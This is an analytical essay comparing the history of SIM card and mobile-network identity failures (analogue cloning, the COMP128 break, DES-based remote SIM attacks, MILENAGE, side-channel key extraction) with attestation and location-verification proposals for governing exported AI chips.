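# What SIM Card and Telecom Hardware Identity Failures Show About Governing AI Chips

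## How SIM cards and AI chips prove their identity

A hardware identity system lets a device prove its identity over a network using a secret that is stored in a chip and should be impossible to read out. The most familiar example is the SIM, the smart card (or its embedded equivalent) that holds a mobile subscriber's identity and secret key. Operators have relied on SIMs since the early 1990s to decide which phones to serve and whom to bill. In that time, attackers have copied SIM secrets, stolen them and found ways around them, and most of this is publicly known.

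AI accelerators, the processors (usually data-centre GPUs) that companies use to train and run AI models, now carry similar secrets. Cloud customers already use these secrets to check that a rented machine is genuine. Some policy researchers and legislators, mostly in the United States, also want to use them to show that an exported chip is still in the country it was sold to, and perhaps to restrict what the chip can do. The Chip Security Act, which would require checks on the location of advanced AI chips, was still a candidate for the Senate's annual defence bill in mid-November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Telecom is the obvious place to look for relevant experience, but a useful comparison requires understanding how each system works.

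### Phones that anyone could copy from the air

Before the digital GSM standard, phones on Britain's analogue network, TACS, identified themselves by transmitting their telephone number and an electronic serial number without encryption. The network admitted any phone whose pair of numbers matched its records, so an eavesdropper with a radio receiver could copy the pair into a second handset, and the network would accept it as the original phone.

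Mayes and Markantonakis (2014), in *Mobile Communication Security Controllers*, identify two separate faults in TACS. The system was designed without encryption, which exposed the pair of numbers that identified a phone. The handsets should also have resisted changes to their identity but were easy to reprogram, so an attacker could use the exposed numbers to make a clone. The problem underlying both faults was that a phone proved its identity by sending the identity itself, so anyone who intercepted it once could repeat it for as long as the account stayed open.

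*Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US* (Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff, 2001) describes two variants of this fraud. In "cloning", criminals used scanners to capture phones' identifying numbers and programmed them into other phones. In "tumbling", they altered phones to transmit a random succession of illegally obtained numbers, which worked best outside the area where the numbers had been issued. By 1995 the two frauds were costing the phone industry about $800 million a year. According to the study, they also led to thefts of phones for cloning and helped drug dealers by providing untraceable phones.

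By the end of the decade, technical countermeasures had all but eliminated both frauds, and Clarke and colleagues found little sign that the criminals had moved on to other kinds of phone fraud. That is a better result than security engineers usually expect. In RCR Wireless' *Carriers Combating 'Clone 'n Roam' Fraud in Markets*, analysts, manufacturers and carriers agree that authentication was the best remedy, but that the cost and time of refitting networks held it back. Under authentication, the phone and the network share an algorithm, and each phone has its own key. The protection came from keeping that key secret, since the phone never had to transmit it, and manufacturers could build this into analogue equipment as well as digital.

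### GSM authentication step by step

Engineers developed GSM in the late 1980s, and the first networks opened in the early 1990s. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, decided to stop relying on the handset for security and to put the subscriber's secret on a separate smart card. One control, the network lock, stayed in the handset. It ties a phone to the operator that subsidised it. So many businesses offer to remove network locks that Mayes and Markantonakis cite this as evidence against handset-based security in general.

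When a customer signs up, the operator allocates an IMSI, the number that identifies a subscriber to mobile networks, and a Ki, a long-term secret key shared only by the SIM and its home operator. The SIM stores both, and the operator keeps its own copy in a central database that later standards call the home subscriber server. GSM documents call the part that holds the keys the Authentication Centre. ETSI's *European digital cellular telecommunications system (Phase 2); Security related network functions* (1994) describes the exchange that follows when a phone asks for service.

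1. The phone identifies the subscriber, normally by a temporary number that stands in for the IMSI.
2. The network sends the phone an unpredictable number, RAND, which is 128 bits long.
3. The phone passes RAND to the SIM, and the SIM computes a response, SRES = A3(Ki, RAND). A3 is a one-way function: anyone with Ki can compute it, but RAND and SRES together should not allow anyone to work back to Ki.
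4. The phone transmits SRES.
5. The network compares SRES with the value that the operator computed from its own copy of Ki, and admits the phone if the two agree.

This is called challenge-response: the SIM proves it holds a secret by answering a fresh random number, without revealing the secret. An eavesdropper can record RAND and SRES, but the recorded answer is useless in the next exchange, which uses a different RAND. The handset only relays messages between the card and the network, so an attacker gains nothing by reprogramming it. The SIM also uses the same two inputs to derive a session key, Kc = A8(Ki, RAND), which the phone uses to encrypt the call. Mayes and Markantonakis admit that this seems to go against the idea of keeping keys out of the handset, but they argue that Kc has no long-term value and changes regularly.

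A subscriber who travels abroad needs service from an operator that has no copy of Ki. In GSM, the home operator keeps Ki and sends the visited network a batch of challenges with the correct answers and session keys. If the visited network runs out of unused sets, ETSI's standard lets it reuse old ones, up to a limit each operator sets. Challenge-response relies on each challenge being new, and in GSM that depends partly on operator policy.

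Card makers usually also carry out "personalisation", the step that writes each subscriber's data, including Ki, into the SIM. Keeping Ki secret therefore depends from the start on the card maker, as well as on the card and the operator.

GSM's designers did not aim very high, and they were open about it. According to Barkan, Biham and Keller, in *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication*, the political climate of the 1980s kept strong cryptography out of civilian hands, and the objective was security equal to that of a fixed telephone line. The standard therefore protected the radio link and left the rest of the system alone. Three gaps in the result matter for what came later:

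- The SIM proves itself to the network, but the network proves nothing to the SIM. A false base station can pose as the operator, and since the network decides whether to encrypt, it can simply leave encryption off.
- The SIM has no means of telling whether a challenge is new.
- A network that has lost track of a temporary number can ask for the IMSI in clear. ETSI's own text calls this a breach, for use "only when necessary".

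The standard also let each operator choose its own A3 and A8 algorithms. Most kept theirs secret, and many adopted an example called COMP128, which researchers later reverse engineered and broke.

### What 3G added

The third generation of mobile networks kept the GSM exchange and put a check in front of it. Under the security architecture that 3GPP (2002), the international standards partnership for mobile networks, specified, the network sends two things, the random number RAND and an authentication token, AUTN. The token contains a sequence number (SQN), a short management field (AMF), and a code that the home operator computes from the shared key K, the 3G counterpart of Ki:

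MAC = f1_K(SQN ‖ RAND ‖ AMF)

Here f1_K is a function keyed with K, and ‖ means that the values are joined end to end. The SIM computes the same code from its own copy of K. If the codes differ, the challenge did not come from anyone who holds the key, and the SIM ends the exchange. If they match, the SIM checks that the sequence number is in the acceptable range, which catches genuine challenges that have been recorded and replayed. The SIM computes its response, f2_K(RAND), only after the network passes both checks, and the network then compares that response with the expected value.

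The sequence check allows for challenges that arrive out of order, which can happen when a phone registers with two parts of a network at once. The specification therefore requires SIMs to be able to accept any of the last 32 numbers generated. Besides the encryption key, the exchange produces an integrity key that lets each side detect signalling messages altered in transit. Operators also gained a published alternative to secret algorithms, Milenage, a set that ETSI's cryptography group built on the widely studied Advanced Encryption Standard.

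The specification includes three explicit assumptions: the home operator trusts the visited network to handle authentication data securely, the links between the two are "adequately secure", and the user trusts the home operator. No computation on the SIM can test these assumptions, because they concern organisations and cables.

3GPP chose this design for maximum compatibility with GSM, to make migration easier. The drawback was that a 3G subscriber could still end up on a 2G network. 3GPP suggests notifying users when their phones move from 3G to 2G, in effect admitting that the old weaknesses would remain exploitable as long as 2G networks operated.

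### Attestation on an AI accelerator

A shared secret works well for an operator checking its own cards, but much less well for a chip designer, whose products go to thousands of buyers and which many outside parties may want to check. Each checker would need a copy of the secret, and each copy would add to the risk of theft.

Public-key cryptography gets round this with a pair of keys. The private key, which stays in the device, produces signatures. The public key, which anyone may have, verifies them but cannot produce them. That leaves the question of why a stranger should believe that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip, and the answer is a device certificate, a signed document linking a device's public key to its maker. (eUICCs, the secure chips that store eSIMs, which are mobile subscriptions delivered as software, carry certificates too.)

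Attestation combines these pieces in a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running. Nvidia publishes only high-level descriptions of how its GPUs do this, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed the process on an H100, a data-centre GPU, by instrumenting the drivers, intercepting the messages and reading the patents. The process runs roughly as follows.

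1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into the chip's fuses and signs a certificate for it. The key cannot change after that.
2. When the GPU starts, it runs code from read-only memory first, and firmware has to pass a signature check before it runs. The chip then mixes its fused secret with measurements of the firmware (cryptographic hashes, in effect fingerprints) to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for this one.
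3. The verifier, a program that the GPU's user runs, collects a chain of five certificates leading from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. It substitutes its own copy of the root, so that a corrupted driver cannot slip in a false one.
4. The verifier asks an Nvidia online service about revocation, that is, whether Nvidia has withdrawn trust from any certificate in the chain before its expiry.
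5. The GPU supplies a report of 64 measurement records, signed with the attestation key.
6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed list of expected measurements for that firmware and driver, and compares them one by one. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the state it should be in.

A careful verifier also includes a fresh random number in its request for the chip to sign, so an attacker cannot reuse a recorded report, just as a fresh RAND stops an attacker from reusing a recorded SRES. Both schemes are challenge-response, but the chip uses a signature instead of GSM's shared-key computation.

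Newer chips use the same arrangement. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that a Blackwell GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after the chain has been validated. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the checks on Nvidia's older Hopper generation and rightly says only that the GPU "is assumed to be" in an expected state if every measurement matches.

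A root of trust is the hardware and keys that the rest of a security system assumes to be sound. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues and published by the Internet's standards body, describes a general architecture in which a device starts in layers, with each layer measuring the next before starting it. No layer measures the bottom one, so claims about it typically come from an "endorser", usually the manufacturer vouching for its own product. The paper also distinguishes trust, a choice someone makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system itself. A valid signature establishes that a certain key signed the report. The verifier still has to trust that the key exists in only one chip and that Nvidia signed certificates only for chips it had made.

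Those premises are hard for outsiders to test on an AI accelerator. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two internal processors performs the attestation, because an Nvidia talk identifies one and the company's patents identify the other. They argue that this does not affect security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. That is probably right, but the uncertainty shows how little of the root of trust outsiders can inspect. Gu and colleagues also found that some control data passing between the main processor and the GPU was not fully protected, and reported this to Nvidia.

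Attestation also gives no information about where a chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes this point about Nvidia's scheme, along with its dependence on the vendor's own hierarchy of keys. Proposals for governing AI chips therefore add two more functions:

- **Location verification** establishes roughly where a chip is. In the ping-based version, a landmark server (a trusted server at a known place) sends a challenge and times the signed reply, and since no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper bound on the chip's distance.
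- **A usage limit** is a restriction on what a device may do, or for how long, that the device itself enforces. In "offline licensing", for instance, the chip needs a licence that its own work gradually uses up, and it slows down or stops when the licence runs out.

Both descriptions follow *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Location verification is the closer of the two to policy. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses its viability and cost as a way of enforcing export controls. Location verification also depends directly on identity, because a timed reply locates a chip only if the key that signed the reply is inside that chip.

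### The matching parts

| Function | Mobile network | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Secret in the device | Ki, in the SIM | Private key, in the chip's fuses |
| Public name of the device | IMSI | Device certificate |
| Proof of identity | Response computed from RAND and Ki | Signed report |
| Party that checks the proof | Operator | Verifier |
| What that party must hold | Its own copy of every Ki | The maker's root certificate |
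| Party that equips the device with its secret | Card maker | Chip designer |

The two systems differ more than the table suggests. A mobile operator fills nearly every role in its system: it allocates the identity, stores the key, checks the response, decides whether to provide service and, as Mayes and Markantonakis note, owns the SIM cards it has issued. For AI chips, these roles belong to different organisations. The designer certifies the chip, a cloud company may own it, a customer may run the verifier, and under some proposals an export authority would act on the result. Birkholz and colleagues call whoever acts on the result the "relying party", which need not have a contract with the chip's owner.

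The two systems also concentrate secrets in different places. An operator's home subscriber server holds a usable copy of every subscriber's key, whereas a verifier's database holds nothing that would help anyone impersonate a chip. However, chip verification depends heavily on the designer's signing keys, because anyone who controlled them could certify a device the designer never made.

### Whom the hardware has to resist

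The largest difference is who wants to extract the secret key. A subscriber normally wants Ki to stay secret, because a stranger with a copy of the SIM could make calls on the subscriber's account. The operator shares this interest, so the SIM mainly has to resist outsiders, who first need to get near it. An AI chip that enforces an export rule may be held by the person the rule targets. That person has the chip in a private building for years, with no operator's shop to visit and no reason to report a fault.

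The Center for a New American Security cites a smuggling case in which the buyer of the chips was itself evading the controls. The buyer set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors before shipping them to China.

Most chip holders are ordinary companies, not adversaries. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that location checks would give honest owners a cheap way to show that their chips have not been diverted. A cloud customer who uses attestation to check a rented GPU is in much the same position as a subscriber with a SIM. But a mechanism meant to catch dishonest owners has to be designed for them, even though they are a minority.

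Hardware designers have dealt with hostile device holders before. Many phone owners wanted the network lock gone, so a trade in removing it grew up. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter by the security engineer Ross Anderson, describes how smart-card protection evolved through a long fight between the pay-TV industry and pirates who cloned subscriber cards. People watching television on cloned cards had no interest in keeping the cards' secrets. Pay TV is arguably a better single precedent for an export-controlled chip than the SIM, but the SIM has a longer and wider record, which covers suppliers, certificates, networks and location as well as the card itself.

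Today's AI chips were designed to resist a different kind of attacker. Gu and colleagues describe the threat model for Nvidia's confidential computing, the feature that includes attestation. The model assumes that whoever runs the host machine may be hostile and may tamper with traffic to the GPU, replace its firmware or even unplug it. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the inside, because they are difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That exclusion is reasonable for a cloud provider, which has a business to protect and many easier ways to misbehave, but less so for a smuggler with 2,400 chips who can afford to ruin a few. The Center for a New American Security acknowledges that commercial mechanisms are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and O'Gara and colleagues want protection against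 attackers "potentially up to and including state-level actors".

In 1991, IBM engineers proposed classifying such attackers as clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders, or funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists with the best equipment. Anderson rates the typical microcontroller as able to stop clever outsiders, but he considers the scheme a bit dated because clever outsiders can now rent the equipment that once belonged to funded organisations.

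Identity checks are also easier to enforce in telecom. A phone is of little use without the network that checks it, so an operator that distrusts a SIM can simply refuse service. An AI accelerator computes just as well when nobody has checked it. Failing an attestation therefore has consequences for the holder only if another party withholds something the holder wants, such as data, a software update or the next shipment, or if the chip itself enforces a usage limit.

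### Four questions for every break

Security failures in these systems range from one copied card to the theft of a supplier's records, but headlines tend to make them sound alike. We can tell them apart by asking four questions, first about the analogue phones.

Attacks on device identity require different kinds of access. Some need only a radio within range, as when attackers used scanners to clone analogue phones. Others need a few hours with the device or a position inside a company. The type of access required matters more for AI chips than for SIMs because the chip's holder already has physical access, which is often the hard part of attacking a stranger's phone.

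Identity failures differ in how many devices one break exposes. If an outsider extracts one key from one card, the operator loses only that card. In a class break, breaking one device, key or design exposes many others. Anderson's examples include the Mifare contactless card, whose reverse engineering compromised both building locks and transport ticketing systems. Analogue phone cloning fell between these two cases, because each capture yielded only one phone's numbers but the same method worked on every phone of that type.

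How long an identity scheme has been in service affects how much equipment is in use when a weakness is found, and whether its designers' assumptions about attackers still hold. Analogue phone networks dated from the 1980s, but cloning fraud flourished in the 1990s, once there were plenty of phones worth copying.

The time needed to repair an identity failure depends on what has to change. Software updates are quick, new cards take longer, and new network equipment takes longer still, as American carriers found when they installed authentication. Some failures can't be repaired in place. Nvidia can update a GPU's firmware, but it can't change a key it burned into the chip's fuses. If that key leaks, the choice is between revoking the certificate and replacing the chip.

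## Secret and outdated algorithms in SIM cards

In GSM, the secret key Ki was only as secure as the algorithm in the SIM card. Many operators used COMP128, which researchers broke in 1998. In 2013, researchers found that many SIMs still protected remote management with a 1970s cipher, long after computers had become fast enough to break it.

### COMP128

COMP128 computes A3 and A8 in one operation. The GSM specification mentions it only as an example, according to *On the Need of Physical Security for Small Embedded Devices* by Zhou, Yu and colleagues. But designing a cryptographic algorithm is specialised work, and by August 1998 COMP128 protected Ki in most of the world's roughly 80 million GSM phones, according to Goldberg's 1998 conference talk, *Cryptanalysis of the GSM Identification Algorithm*.

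The industry never officially published the design, but according to a university lecture, *A3/A8 & COMP128* (Brumley, 2004), a document leaked in 1997 contained most of the algorithm, and reverse engineering supplied the missing four to six lines. Marc Briceno, director of a small programmers' group called the Smartcard Developer Association, took the algorithm to the Berkeley cryptographers Ian Goldberg and David Wagner. They found the flaw within a day, as American Banker's *Smart Cards* reported, and the group announced it on 13 April 1998.

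COMP128 is a hash function that scrambles the key Ki and the network's challenge together into a short answer. A good hash function quickly spreads the influence of every input bit across the whole output. COMP128 did this too slowly, so some pairs of different challenges produced identical answers, and each match revealed a small part of Ki. An attacker could therefore recover Ki a piece at a time instead of guessing all 128 bits at once.

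Barkan and colleagues estimated that the attack takes about 2^17 (roughly 131,000) chosen challenges, whereas trying every possible key would take up to 2^128 attempts. The attacker must choose the challenges, so listening to a phone's ordinary traffic is not enough. Goldberg (1998), writing to a cryptography mailing list the day after the announcement, gave a figure of 175,000 challenges, which took just under eight hours with the card in a reader. More than 90% of possible keys were weak enough for this to work. Goldberg thought that operators could make the attack about eight times harder by issuing only the strongest keys, but was not certain of the figure. They could also limit how often a SIM would answer, or use a better hash function.

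The attacker needed the card for most of a working day to extract Ki, which was enough to clone the SIM, charge calls to the subscriber and decrypt the subscriber's conversations. On the day of the announcement, Wagner (1998) thought it "a bit premature" to conclude that the attack could also be done by radio. Barkan and colleagues later estimated that a false base station could collect the necessary responses in a few hours, since a GSM SIM cannot check whether a base station is genuine.

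### Ten zeros in the session key

The researchers also found that COMP128 always set the last ten bits of Kc, the nominally 64-bit session key, to zero. This left 54 effective bits, so trying every key took 1,024 times less work. The weakness helped anyone who could record the radio signal, even without access to the card.

The slow mixing looked like a mistake, but the ten zeros looked deliberate. Markoff (1998) quoted Briceno in the *New York Times* article *Researchers Crack Code In Cell Phones* as saying he could think of no explanation except deliberate weakening. Phil Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, agreed, though Qualcomm had developed a rival to GSM. Stewart Baker, a former lawyer for the US National Security Agency, replied that there might be other reasons. Markoff found little evidence of government interference other than the zeros.

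The suspicion was plausible. Barkan and colleagues describe another GSM cipher, A5/2, as a weakened algorithm that the industry developed because export rules restricted the stronger A5/1. But outsiders in 1998 had no good way to settle the question. If the industry had published COMP128 before operators bought cards, someone would probably have noticed the zeros and asked what they were for.

### The industry's reply

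At the time, Pacific Bell was advertising its GSM service in San Francisco on billboards that showed a sheep and a cell phone, with the boast that only the phone could not be cloned. The North American GSM Alliance, which represented Pacific Bell's mobile business and other suppliers, replied that laboratory copies of SIMs were nothing new and that nobody had cloned a GSM handset since the technology came on the market in 1992. George Schmitt, president of the carrier Omnipoint, congratulated the researchers and denied that there was any risk of fraud.

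This was a reasonable claim about fraud in 1998. Someone cloning an analogue phone needed only a radio receiver within range, whereas someone cloning a GSM phone needed its SIM for eight hours and got only one key. William Barr, president of the Smart Card Forum, an industry body, told American Banker that the damage was limited to a single phone and that operators could reissue cards cheaply. The bad news, he said, was how easily the cryptography had been broken.

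This defence is weak because the method worked on every unprotected COMP128 card, and attacks tend to get easier. By 2004, according to Brumley, improved versions took less than an hour. Zhou and colleagues later found cloning kits on sale online for about $10, and pointed out that a dishonest retailer could copy SIMs before selling them. By then some banks were sending one-time passwords to customers' phones, so a copied SIM could be worth much more than free calls.

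Brumley reports a second reply, in which the GSM committee said that COMP128 was just an example and that operators should come up with their own algorithms. That was true, but operators who adopted the example had no published analysis to warn them, and two outsiders could find the flaw in a day. An example algorithm needs the same checking as a standard once most of an industry uses it.

### Successors that also stayed secret

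The GSM Association, the operators' trade body, developed two replacements, COMP128-2 and COMP128-3, and kept both unpublished. They spread widely in Europe. But when Zhou and colleagues ran tests in 2010, twelve years after the break, many SIMs in other countries still used the first version, and operators sometimes still issued it. Zhou and colleagues tested cards from two operators and four manufacturers and extracted the keys from all of them by measuring power consumption, a method the next section covers.

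Meanwhile, some operators kept the old algorithm but added protections, commonly by making a SIM lock itself after a set number of challenges. The limit had to be higher than the number an honest customer's card would receive in its lifetime, so the improved attacks could still succeed before reaching it. From 2009 some operators issued cards that also locked if they detected too many suspicious patterns in the challenges. Zhou and colleagues considered this the best available defence against the original kind of attack, though it did not protect against attacks that used power measurements.

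They also argue that keeping COMP128 secret hurt the defenders, because far fewer researchers worked on how to implement it safely in a card.

Secrecy did hold for some time, however. The replacements existed by 2004, and in March 2011 De Gregorio (2011) told a mailing list for open-source phone software that their designs had still not leaked. They had leaked by November 2013, when Redon (2013), in *COMP128v23*, compared publicly available code for both versions with the output of a real SIM and found that the values matched. A delay of seven years or more is useful for a card that a customer may replace every few years, but less useful if operators keep issuing the same design for decades.

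### An old cipher that nobody had retired

Publishing an algorithm does not help if nobody withdraws it when it becomes outdated. DES, an American encryption standard from the 1970s, was public, and cryptographers had studied it exhaustively, but its 56-bit key was so short that later computers could try every possible key.

Operators manage SIMs remotely by sending special text messages, which the phone passes straight to the card. These messages can install software, so the card is supposed to accept only those with a valid cryptographic signature. *SIM cards are prone to remote hacking* (2013), from the Berlin security firm SRLabs, explains that operators could choose modern ciphers for these messages, but that many SIMs, and possibly most, still used the older DES cipher. Many cards also answered an invalid message with a signed error, from which an attacker could work out the DES key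 in minutes on an ordinary computer.

The attacker could carry out this break without being near the card, just by exchanging text messages with the phone. With the key, the attacker could install software that sent texts, changed voicemail numbers and reported the phone's location. A second flaw, found on cards from at least two major makers, let installed software escape its restrictions and read the rest of the card, including the IMSI and Ki. Attackers could therefore clone these SIMs remotely, whereas the 1998 attack required having the SIM in hand for a whole day.

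The Register (2013) explained the widely quoted estimate of 750 million vulnerable phones. About half of the six billion mobiles in service still used DES, and Nohl's team had found a quarter of its 1,000 test cards vulnerable, so the estimate was a quarter of three billion. *Hacking expert says mobile firms moved fast to fix cyber bug* (2013), a Reuters report published by Firstpost, put Nohl's estimate at more than 500 million. A thousand cards cannot represent hundreds of operators very well, so either number could be far off. SRLabs wrote only of "possibly millions" of cards at risk of remote cloning, the worst outcome.

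At first the operators' response looked excellent. Ten days after the disclosure, Nohl said that nearly every carrier the team had spoken to had fixed the problem without replacing cards. He had planned to demonstrate part of the attack on SIMs from five carriers at the Black Hat security conference, but had to cancel because all five had blocked it.

By late September Nohl was much less happy, complaining in The Register's *How I hacked SIM cards with a single text* (2013) that the industry had not repaired the more serious flaw, which let software escape its restrictions. Nohl also alleged that the American carrier Sprint did not authenticate SIM updates at all, and that Vodafone and Telefonica were still issuing DES cards. Vodafone's British arm replied that strong encryption had been mandatory in the UK for many years. According to Nohl, Gemalto, the largest SIM maker, had said that the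 escape flaw did not matter because cards would run only signed software. That argument depends on the signing key staying secret, which DES could no longer guarantee.

The two accounts are probably compatible. A carrier can quickly filter suspicious messages in its network and change some card settings remotely, but a fault in the card's own software may last until the customer gets a new SIM, which SRLabs expected to take years. At the end of 2013, Nohl and Melette reported in *Mobile network attack evolution* that operators had begun filtering and had patched some of their weak cards, but that many cards worldwide had other weak settings. In a later follow-up, SRLabs wrote that "many, but not most" networks had adopted the 2013 recommendations. It also tested more than 800 cards over several years and found that about 9% contained an application that would obey unsigned messages, which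 is worse than relying on DES. None of the newest cards had this problem.

### MILENAGE, an example open to review

3G operators could also choose their own authentication algorithms, and many would again want someone else to supply them. 3GPP offered another example set, MILENAGE, but took a very different approach.

3GPP's *Specification of the MILENAGE algorithm set* (2025), the latest edition of the public document, describes how MILENAGE was designed. ETSI's group of cryptographers, SAGE, and three manufacturers began work in August 2000 and aimed to finish by November. With so little time, they built MILENAGE around Rijndael, the public cipher that soon became the Advanced Encryption Standard, instead of inventing a new one. The project had a budget of 16.75 person-months, with about 14% for design and 60% for evaluation. Two parties outside the design and evaluation teams wrote their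 own versions from the specification to check that it was complete. The algorithms were required to last at least 20 years.

MILENAGE lets each operator set a value called OP, which can be kept secret and makes the operator's version behave differently from everyone else's. SAGE designed the algorithms to be secure even if OP is public, but noted that a secret OP gives an attacker "one more hurdle". It also advised operators to store only a value derived from OP on each card, different for every card. This is a small example of designing against a class break, because an attacker who took apart one SIM could otherwise learn the OP for the operator's whole network.

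SAGE saw no security obstacle to publishing all this, and also released its own evaluation, *Report on the Design and Evaluation of the MILENAGE Algorithm Set* (ETSI SAGE, 2000). Within about three months, two Qualcomm cryptographers told 3GPP in *Analysis of the Milenage Algorithm Set* (Hawkes and Rose, 2001) that the design failed to meet its own criteria, and recommended changing its middle stage. Their most serious attack took about 2^65 steps, some 280 trillion times the number of challenges needed for the COMP128 attack. It predicted one output without revealing the key, and it required a sequence number to repeat, which does not happen in normal use. Hawkes and Rose thought that MILENAGE would "probably be adequately secure" as it stood.

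Outside scrutiny of Milenage has continued. *Security analysis of the Milenage-construction based on a PRF* (2023) re-examines its mathematical structure. In *TR 35.937* (2024), 3GPP was drafting an evaluation of a successor with longer keys, and ETSI SAGE has publicly answered questions about that design from Thales, a defence and electronics company.

Publication accounts for only part of the difference between COMP128 and MILENAGE. The designers of MILENAGE also had another decade of cryptographic research, a well-tested cipher to start from and a less restrictive political climate. Publication also did not protect the physical card. SAGE left protection against power measurement to the card makers, and researchers who presented at Black Hat later measured power consumption to clone 3G and 4G SIMs that used MILENAGE.

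### Unpublished designs in AI chips

AI accelerators use better algorithms than 1990s SIMs did. Nvidia's GPUs sign their attestation reports with a standard elliptic-curve method and fingerprint their firmware with a standard hash function, and cryptographers have examined both for many years. A home-made algorithm with a flaw like COMP128's is therefore unlikely. The risk of an algorithm becoming outdated, as DES did, is harder to rule out, because a chip may stay in use for many years with parts that its maker cannot update.

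The systems around the algorithms remain secret, mainly the circuits that hold the key and much of the firmware that controls when it is used.

Chip makers have reasons to keep their designs secret. The designs are among their most valuable property, and competitors would study them closely. Parts of a chip may also belong to suppliers who license them under confidentiality terms. There is also a security argument for secrecy, because a published design helps attackers as well as reviewers, and a maker cannot patch a flaw in silicon. COMP128 gives this argument some support, since the algorithm went unbroken for years while its design was secret, until two good cryptographers saw it and broke it in about a day.

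The usual argument against secret algorithms is Kerckhoffs' principle, cited by Zhou and colleagues, which holds that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Briceno and Goldberg (1999) blamed GSM's flaws on the closed procedure that produced them. Counterpane Systems had blamed the design process for a flaw in an American digital phone cipher, also the work of an industry body, in its *CMEA Press Release* (1997), a year before the COMP128 break. Wagner told American Banker that the group could not have broken COMP128 so quickly if the design had been open to public scrutiny.

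I think both sides are right, but about different stages of a product's life. Public review is most valuable before manufacturing, when fixing a flaw requires only a redesign. Publishing the design of a chip already in service might expose flaws that nobody can repair. If so, the case for disclosure is much stronger for future accelerators than for those already installed.

Confidential review is a possible compromise. Zhou and colleagues note that most smart-card companies have products that independent laboratories have evaluated, and that governments and banks often require this. Such evaluation was much less common for SIMs because certification takes time and money. An export authority could reasonably rely on a laboratory it trusts, but a foreign buyer might not accept that laboratory's findings, and a rival government almost certainly would not.

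Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) address that last case in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. They call for highly vetted, open-source hardware designs for three functions: secure boot (checking software before the chip runs it), confidential computing and tamper resistance. Chip makers would then have to adopt those designs in their leading products. This would reveal much less than publishing the design of a whole accelerator, because makers could keep secret the circuits that do the AI calculations, which are probably what competitors most want to see.

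Even with an open design, someone must still check that a chip matches what was published. This is fairly easy for an algorithm, and Redon only had to compare the code's output with a card's. But a circuit can produce all the correct outputs and still contain something extra. Baker and colleagues therefore list scanning a chip's physical layout and checking it against the design files as an open research problem. They also warn that insecure AI chips may need replacing, and that on-chip verification faces severe security problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust. Partly for that reason, they also consider separate monitoring devices that both sides could inspect and then attach to existing chips.

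## Extracting keys from the hardware

Reviewers have published no practical way to work out the key from MILENAGE's outputs. But reviewers examine an algorithm as mathematics, and a SIM has to run it on a physical chip. The current the chip draws, the time it takes and the faint radio signals it gives off can all vary with the key. Between 2002 and 2015, researchers used these leaks, called side channels, to extract keys from successive generations of SIM. In 2025, other researchers extracted attestation keys from the kind of server that hosts AI accelerators, using a different method that also required physical access.

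### How a chip leaks its key

A transistor draws much of its current when it switches between 0 and 1, so changing eight bits at once uses slightly more power than changing one. The changing currents produce electromagnetic emissions that carry much the same information. Timing can also leak information if a program takes a longer path or reads a different part of memory for some values than for others.

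One measurement reveals very little because electrical noise hides the small differences in power use. Attackers can still use these differences because processors handle keys in pieces, typically eight bits at a time, and each piece has only 256 possible values. For each value, an attacker can predict how the power use would vary from one challenge to the next, then keep the value whose predictions best fit the measurements. A 128-bit key has 16 such pieces, so the attacker tests 4,096 guesses instead of 2^128. Cryptographers call this method power analysis. The 1998 attack on COMP128 also recovered Ki piece by piece, but only because the algorithm mixed its inputs too slowly. Power analysis works even on algorithms without that flaw.

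Zhou and colleagues cite a rule for how much measuring this takes. If ρ is the correlation between the correct guess's predictions and the measurements, the number of measurements needed, n, follows

n ∝ 1/ρ²

Halving the correlation between the chip's power use and the attacker's predictions means the attacker needs four times as many measurements, and cutting it tenfold means a hundred times as many. Designers reduce the correlation mainly through masking and hiding. Masking combines the chip's data with fresh random numbers, so that the values the chip handles no longer match the attacker's predictions. Hiding makes the power use steadier or varies the timing. Neither removes the leak entirely, and evaluators usually find that an attack still works with enough measurements. Designers can also limit how often the chip uses the same key.

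### Three studies of SIM cards

In May 2002, IBM researchers announced that they could extract Ki from a SIM running the original COMP128 in one or two minutes. They needed the card in hand and some inexpensive equipment. The card had to answer only seven challenges, compared with about 150,000 in the 1998 attack, according to the Wall Street Journal report *IBM Researchers to Unveil Crack in Cellphone Security* (Delaney, 2002).

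The IBM team had first tried standard power analysis and failed, presumably because the card makers had added protection. But COMP128 uses a lookup table that was too large for the cards' slow processors to handle in one piece, so programmers split it in two. A card's power use showed which half it was reading, and which half it read depended on the key. Neither the large table nor the split was a mistake in itself, and a reviewer who looked only at the algorithm would have had no reason to notice the leak.

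IBM also had a fix to sell, which Tech Monitor described as having the card replace the single lookup with a series of random ones that revealed nothing. SchlumbergerSema, then the largest SIM maker, told Delaney that the old algorithm's weakness was well known and that the risk of large-scale fraud was "really minimal". It estimated that about half the SIMs in Asia and North America still used that algorithm, and fewer than 30% in Europe. Gemplus, the second-largest maker, estimated 50% to 60% of all cards in use. Both companies still sold such cards, although most of their shipments used the newer versions.

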